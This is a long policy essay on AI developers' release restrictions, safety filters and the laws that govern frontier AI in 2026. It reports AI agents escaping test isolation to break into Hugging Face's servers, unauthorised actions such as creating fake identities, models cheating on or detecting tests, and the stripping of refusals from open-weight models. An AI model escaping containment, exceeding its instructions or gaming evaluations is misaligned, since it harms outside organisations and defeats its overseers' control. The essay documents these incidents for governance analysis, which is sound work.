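OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April and reserved less restricted versions for people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. If a user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw, the public version refuses or offers safer help. The version for verified defenders writes the code but won't try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI previewed in May for people who protect critical infrastructure, will also try the code on a live system.

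OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public model. Users of the most permissive versions must protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who took over an account would gain its privileges. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September. It would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

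Developers under competition should find this kind of limit easier to keep than withholding a whole model. Most customers want help with office work or ordinary programming and will never ask for an attack on a live system. The developer can sell to them immediately and lose only the little business it would have had from people who fail or refuse its checks.

Vetting can fail if an approved organisation doesn't protect its access. Reports that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems were under investigation by May, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic's Mythos*.

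### How Opus 5.5 reroutes risky requests

On Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's filters check every request, along with everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. A document can therefore trigger a filter even if the user typed nothing suspicious. What happens next depends on the subject, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains:

| What the filter detects | What happens |
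|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing attack code | Opus 4.8 answers instead |
| Biology with harmful as well as useful applications, such as some virology | Opus 5 answers instead |
| Certain work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers instead |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays with the older model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so that they can edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. Software developers who use Claude through the API have to set up the switching; otherwise the request stops.

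Unlike a flat refusal, rerouting still gives an answer to a legitimate user who triggers the filter by mistake. A criminal gets help only from an older, less capable model, which has its own filters and may refuse. But the protection weakens as the substitute model improves. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent risky biology questions put to it to Opus 4.8, and later sent them to the more capable Opus 5.

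At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). But it at first rerouted almost all biology questions, so a biologist might have got little use from the model. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter and cut biology rerouting by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. In September, shortly before its share offering, it released updates that addressed complaints about cost and excessive refusals.

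These changes fit the idea that competition for customers loosens safeguards, but they also fit Anthropic's plan at launch to reduce false alarms through further testing. A filter does not become less safe when it stops blocking questions about lab results. To tell whether the safeguards weakened, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the changes.

The filter on AI development can protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public, because people who can't use Claude to build a frontier model are less able to compete with Anthropic. Fable 5 at first gave such users deliberately worse help without notifying them, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Silicon Canals. Outside researchers objected that they couldn't know when this was happening. Opus 5.5 notifies the user of the switch.

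### How soon others have the same ability

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that in April, Anthropic expected other companies to release models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. Tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

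Anthropic's restriction kept some of its value at that point because OpenAI had also put limits on its model, so a criminal whom Anthropic turned away would have met filters there too. The restriction loses most of its value when somebody offers the same ability without effective limits. Open-weight models are the most likely source, because people can alter the weights to remove a model's refusals and then share the result. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics, said that removing refusals adds no new abilities but produces answers the original model would not have given, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

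Open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, according to the most recent estimates. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated just over four months in September 2026, and Epoch AI has given a similar average. Epoch scores models' overall ability on its Capabilities Index and measures the lag as the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. Epoch's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an earlier average of three months, equal to about 7 points on the index, or roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

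*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. The lag on secret tests may therefore be a better guide to how long a restriction can work.

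An open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview by early August with a lag of four months, or would match it in February 2027 with a lag of ten. An overall average may also be wrong for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. This shows that a useful part of the ability had reached a model whose developer can't withdraw it. It doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, because a published fix shows where to look, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown flaw.

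These measurements compare models that are already available. If a company waits four months to release a finished model, an open-weight rival may have nearly caught up by launch day. But rivals can train on a released model's answers, so keeping the model private may slow them down too.

Even a four-month lead protects only software whose makers repair it in time and whose users install the repair. By early June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them.

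OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Limits on those models would make the two companies' own restrictions more effective, but would also remove some of the companies' cheapest competitors. That is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the warning false.

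### Who is left out

Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's largest companies, but JPMorgan Chase was the only bank. Within days, directors of one Asian bank were asking their chief executive how the bank could join, according to *Release tension* (2026). A small bank may need the same protection but has less influence over a developer. Exclusivity can also be good marketing, so a developer that restricts a release may lose less business than it appears to.

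Anthropic has tried to reduce this imbalance. It offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It later set aside another $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, and the roughly 200 that had access in June were at most about one in a thousand of those.

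Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that choosing who gets frontier models is a new form of power, and that nobody has settled who should hold it. Some of the organisations that Anthropic chose are its business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all in the first group, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

Outside researchers also depend on developers' goodwill for early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets access during a staged release, so that researchers needn't fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Such a board could also include small organisations that a company might overlook. It would need a way to keep dangerous models secure, and developers would have to give up the power to grant early access as a valuable favour. In April, Anthropic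 suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but it still chooses its own partners.

### Danger before release

Limits on customers do not prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is using it internally. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, The Straits Times reported. Some of these models had not been released. No customer had asked for the attack, so a staged release or a list of vetted users would not have stopped it. Better isolation, closer monitoring or not running the test might have prevented it.

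The break-in resembled escapes that Anthropic and Meta reported from internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved organisations. Vetting users reduces the chance of misuse, but it can't stop a model from exceeding its instructions.

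Companies also use unreleased models for everyday work. In August, Anthropic disclosed one that it called Model 2, which appeared to be more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff used it heavily for programming, AI agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident than before in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models' abilities.

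Competition puts much less pressure on this kind of restriction. A company that keeps a model to itself loses sales, but it can still use the model to help build the next one, and its rivals can't study or copy it. A race might even encourage companies to keep their best models private, which would give them the kind of secret lead that makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

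By November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about what to do with their newest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than those on sale and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, others thought the companies should stop training new ones, and the more hopeful believed researchers could fix the problems. Some of those who knew the models feared that executives would put profits before safety.

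The people were anonymous, and the account doesn't show how many employees held each view. But the companies' replies are consistent with a serious dispute. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

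As a compromise, a developer could offer a powerful model through specialised products for business, science or mathematics, without giving outsiders general access to it. Anthropic already does something similar with Claude Security, which lets business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. Customers would have fewer ways to misuse the model, but the developer's own staff and agents would still work with it directly.

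## Legal limits on public use

Developers can lift their own restrictions on a model as soon as a rival makes them too expensive, but they cannot lift legal ones. Some laws limit the product, some limit who may use it and where, and others allow its sale but make carelessness more expensive. How these laws affect competition depends largely on whether they apply to every seller.

### Binding one seller or all of them

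The two-company game from Askell and colleagues shows the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma version, two careful companies get 3 each and two careless ones get 1 each. If only one is careless, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Suppose a government now fines careless companies 2:

| Who faces the fine | Company A | Company B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Careless | Careless | 1, 1 |
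| Only A | Careful | Careless | 0, 4 |
| Both | Careful | Careful | 3, 3 |

If only A faces the fine, A becomes careful but B still does better by being careless. A ends up with less than it had without the law, which gives it a good reason to fight the law or leave the country. If both face the fine, each can be careful without falling behind the other, and neither has to pay. The fine also has to be large enough, because if it were less than 1, both companies would stay careless and pay it.

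Gan's takeoff model points the same way, because waiting a month costs a firm much less if its rivals wait too.

Requiring all developers to test their models for a minimum period keeps competition from shortening the tests, but it doesn't limit how fast companies develop models. If every developer had to test each new model for three months, none could gain an advantage by testing for only one, though each would still hurry to start testing first.

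Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by arguing that one company would lose too much by being careful alone. Williams and Freund reply in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that if this is right, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation.

### Approval before release

A drug company can't sell a new medicine, and Boeing can't deliver a new type of airliner, until a regulator has reviewed the evidence that it is safe. A company that skips tests therefore risks a rejection that delays the product by more time than skipping them saved.

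If a model needs approval before release, testing it for longer could bring it to market sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review takes two months and a failed application adds another six. A developer that tests its model for one month has a 50% chance of passing, and one that tests for three months has a 95% chance. The first developer reaches the market after six months on average, and the second after 5.3. Without the review, the first would have released its model two months before the second.

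The example assumes that the regulator can tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one. Drug regulators can count how many patients recovered in a trial, but AI evaluators have much weaker evidence, because models cheat on tests and sometimes detect that they are being tested. A regulator that relied on such tests might delay harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

China comes closest to having an approval system for language models. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. The reviews concentrate on political and other forbidden content, and they haven't stopped Chinese developers from releasing models quickly.

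No American law requires approval for a language model, but the government has intervened in some releases. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for a time. Amodei's proposal would let the government block risky training.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that officials could use such powers to shut down models because they dislike the owner or the output. It argues that the White House has already applied its own evaluation framework unfairly, and it wants a clear threshold for intervention and a judge to hear the government's case. Anthropic's draft bill included such a threshold, under which a model would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more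 than $1 billion of damage. A regulator that blocked one company's model and approved a rival's for political reasons would also recreate the problem of a rule that binds only one seller.

Another objection is that approval is slow. Developers release about 15 models a month, too many for a regulator to review each one thoroughly. A law could cover only the largest models and set a deadline, after which a company could release its model unless the regulator objected. During the review, the public could still use the models already on sale and would miss only the new model's improvements.

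A long review would be harder to defend. Open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. If American companies had to wait a year for approval and foreign companies didn't, people might be able to download a foreign model of similar ability eight months before the American one went on sale.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union lets developers release a model without asking permission, but it can intervene afterwards. Under its AI Act, a company that is knowingly building a model in the most advanced category must notify the European Commission. The company must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

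The Commission prefers to start with technical talks between the company and its AI Office. If those fail, it can:

- demand information, or access to the model so that it can run its own evaluation;
- require the company to reduce a risk;
- request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

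Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission must have found a serious and substantiated concern in its evaluation before it can ask a company to reduce risk. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Refusing to provide information or access can itself lead to a fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

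A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A developer might accept that fine for a lasting lead over its rivals. Losing the European market would be much worse, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

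These powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek therefore all face the same law there. A developer can still release its model elsewhere first. Google launched Bard in the EU about four months after launching it in the US and UK, while Ireland's privacy regulator was asking questions. During the delay, Google continued to compete with Microsoft in other markets.

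Open-weight models are harder to restrict because the Commission can ask a developer to stop distributing a model but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Only a check before publication can fully work for these models, and only if every country with a capable developer requires one.

The first test of the Commission's new powers concerns harm that happened before release. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations during tests, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission is planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December. The Commission has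 confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Lawmakers included this exemption to avoid hindering research, as an introductory passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested another interpretation, that the break-ins show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

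It is also unclear when testing ends and use begins. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, the Act could cover a model that staff use every day, though Apollo sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. If the exemption turns out to be broad, the Act will restrain companies when they sell a model but not when they use it to build the next one, so a developer could avoid much of the Act by using its best model only internally.

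Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into X after such images, made with Grok, appeared there. A ban like this stops companies from attracting users by permitting what their rivals refuse, but it doesn't slow the development of frontier models.

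### Limits on users and places

In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These are the two largest school districts in the United States, but such bans have little effect on competition between developers. They apply equally to every developer, so each loses some young users, and they don't require any developer to test a model for longer. Students can also use the same chatbots at home. The main drawback of the bans is that some students lose a useful tool. Districts could reduce this harm with exceptions, for example for students with disabilities.

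Age limits affect developers more directly because the company has to enforce them. The main target is companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering them to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, providing therapy or having sexually explicit conversations, among other things. From 2027, a company would have needed a reasonable basis for deciding that a user was not a child. The attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, and parents could have sued, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*.

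Few companies could honestly have promised what the bill required, because a language model can produce almost any text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, partly because he feared it would keep minors from using these tools at all. If it had become law, it would have reduced the incentive to design chatbots that children become attached to, but it would have had much less effect on how quickly OpenAI or Google released frontier models.

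State attorneys general have pressed AI companies directly. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 44 of them wrote to companies in August 2025 about sexualised conversations with minors, and that 42 demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" in December.

Governments can also block a service across a whole country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI made the service unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after giving users more information and control over their data and asking them to confirm their age. The order therefore led to some safeguards, but people who relied on ChatGPT lost access in the meantime. Because the order applied only to OpenAI,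 Italians could switch to a competitor. Other developers can gain users from an order like this, but they also learn that they could face one themselves.

### Publishing and reporting duties

California and New York have tried to penalize developers for secrecy and broken promises without restricting sales. California's SB 53 came first, and its full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

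| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Report on a new model | Due by the time of release | Due by the time of release |
| Report on a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
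| Report if people are in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under both laws, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York is creating an office that will receive its reports and have the power to add requirements.

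If SB 53 had applied in 2025 and Grok 4 exceeded its computing threshold, xAI could not lawfully have published the model's system card six weeks after releasing the model. Google might have argued that the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside the law, which exempts models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. That would have been harder to argue for a model that the general public could use. These rules hardly slow a developer that has finished its tests, and they help developers check whether their rivals are being careful. However, developers submit the summaries about internal use to the state in confidence, so the summaries don't help companies learn about each other's unreleased models.

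SB 53 also lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed the accusation. But companies decide what their frameworks require. A developer under pressure from a rival can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep a clause that lowers its requirements when a competitor is careless.

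The penalties are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion earns it in about 10 minutes. A fine this small would change nothing in the two-company game. The laws probably work more through publicity and the risk that a false statement will cause trouble with investors or in court.

Legal definitions of a safety incident may also exclude serious warning signs. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, contributes to a catastrophe, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an agent escaped a test and broke into another company's servers, the incident might not qualify.

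These laws are less of a threat to small companies than many other laws are. A start-up that builds products on Claude isn't a frontier developer, and one that trains a huge model but earns less than $500 million has fewer duties and faces no civil penalties under SB 53. The California legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models could become dangerous later and might need another law. A fixed computing threshold can miss models that become more capable through better training methods, so the state must review its definitions every year from 2027.

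### Federal law after the 2026 elections

In early December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The major companies have accepted the White House Accord, but it is nonbinding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, which means replacing state rules with federal ones.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

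The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original version would have barred states from adding requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws.

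Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take control in January, but it is unclear which committees will handle AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for compulsory safety rules for frontier developers. President Trump could veto such rules. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

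A national law would fit the argument for binding every seller. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, also argues that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of strict states. But a weak national law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act would require very little of any seller. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum that states could exceed would keep stricter state laws in force, though companies would still face several sets of rules.

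### Lawsuits

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, without requiring a regulator to approve its models first. A company that expects to pay has a reason to take care beforehand. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. By November, at least eight states were suing over the chatbot's alleged harm to users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

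California's suit of 16 November is more relevant to the race because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

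California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, while one violation for each of a million misled users would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. Taking away profits could do more to discourage rushed releases, because it removes the reward for releasing early. The amount would be hard to calculate, though, because nobody knows how much OpenAI would have earned with better-supervised tests.

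OpenAI complains that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The two-company game partly supports this complaint, because an order that slowed only OpenAI would help Anthropic and Google, even if OpenAI deserved it. But other developers would also learn from a ruling against OpenAI that they could be sued next. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, so they would have good reason to improve their tests before anyone sues them.

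### Compulsory insurance

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause, since people who sue can't collect more than the company has. Compulsory insurance could partly solve this problem by making the developer pay for its risk in advance.

Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage and the developer has only $4 billion. Another three months of testing would reduce the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, but would cost $70 million in lost sales. Without insurance, the tests would save the developer 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million, so it would skip them. An insurer responsible for all $10 billion could lower its premium by $100 million if the developer did the tests, which would more than cover the lost sales.

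Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) therefore asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurers reduce more harm than they encourage. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

According to Trout, insurance could help most where companies have the least incentive to be careful. That incentive is weak when a company couldn't pay for its worst accident, competition rewards haste, managers are overconfident or everyone expects a government bailout. Insurance is also more promising for disasters that hurt third parties than for small faults that hurt customers, who can already punish the company. Trout finds several of these problems in frontier AI, including a race for market share and too little spending on safety research that would also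 benefit rivals.

Insurers may reduce harm if they charge careless companies more, inspect their work, leave them to pay part of each loss or refuse to cover them. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and accepted paperwork as proof of safety. Competition among insurers could therefore weaken safeguards, as competition among developers might.

Trout proposes a law with these features:

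- It requires developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and leaves routine accidents alone.
- It encourages them to form one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own.
- It prohibits "pure captives", insurers that belong to the company they insure and so move the risk from one pocket to another.

Trout also thinks the system would work best if the law made developers liable even without proof of negligence, or made them the only party liable. Trout expects a broader mandate with low coverage and few restrictions on the type of insurer to work less well, and doesn't expect the better arrangement to emerge without a mandate.

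The hardest part would be setting the price. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, while an AI insurer would have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened. It could roughly price the risk of a large cyberattack, perhaps from the record of smaller ones, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy.

A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, could still give them an unusual reason to care about one another's precautions. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to share the cost of each other's accidents, each would want strict inspections of the other. Inspectors would need to see unreleased models, so the insurer would also have to stop the inspectors from passing one developer's secrets to another.

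## Agreements to slow down together

Courts and insurers can make carelessness more expensive, but they don't limit how fast developers release models. Developers that want to slow down without falling behind have therefore asked for rules that would slow their rivals too.

An agreement to slow down has to specify which developers it binds, what it limits, who checks compliance and what the penalty is for a breach. If it leaves out a company close to the frontier, that company can take the lead while the others wait. If the penalty is smaller than the benefit of getting ahead by cheating, the agreement won't hold even among the companies it covers.

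### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

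Later that year, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a pause that would begin only when a test found something dangerous. A developer whose model failed an agreed set of tests would stop the related work and notify the others, who would stop theirs too. Work would resume once adequate precautions were in place. Because the others would also stop, a developer that discovered a danger would fall less far behind by admitting it. But it could avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly, which is a reason to prefer the version of the scheme in which a single auditor tests every developer's models.

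The employees' letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was more modest. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

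The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help the government and other laboratories prepare. The statement committed OpenAI to very little, since it named neither a speed nor a capability that would trigger a slowdown.

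AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. The group suggests that starting with American regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

### OpenAI slows down alone

Axios reported that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that the company might have to pace development to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities. Fortune (2026) described the two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

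According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

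OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. A rival that doesn't monitor its models can spend that computing power on research. OpenAI proposed no joint rule to address this in its August statement, but later asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. Its competitors in the state would then have to use a similar amount of computing power for monitoring, though the requirement would not limit how fast any of them advanced.

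The pause also didn't stop AI from speeding up OpenAI's research. In mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026).

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) argued that the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thought current models were more useful for this research because they could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study those problems directly. He also argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work.

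Amodei saw urgency because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the break-in at Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, including during training.
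2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without evaluators or a similar check, a company that agreed to slow down would have to take its rivals' word that they had slowed down too.

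Because laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

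### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader requirement to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then helps build the next generation.

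Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

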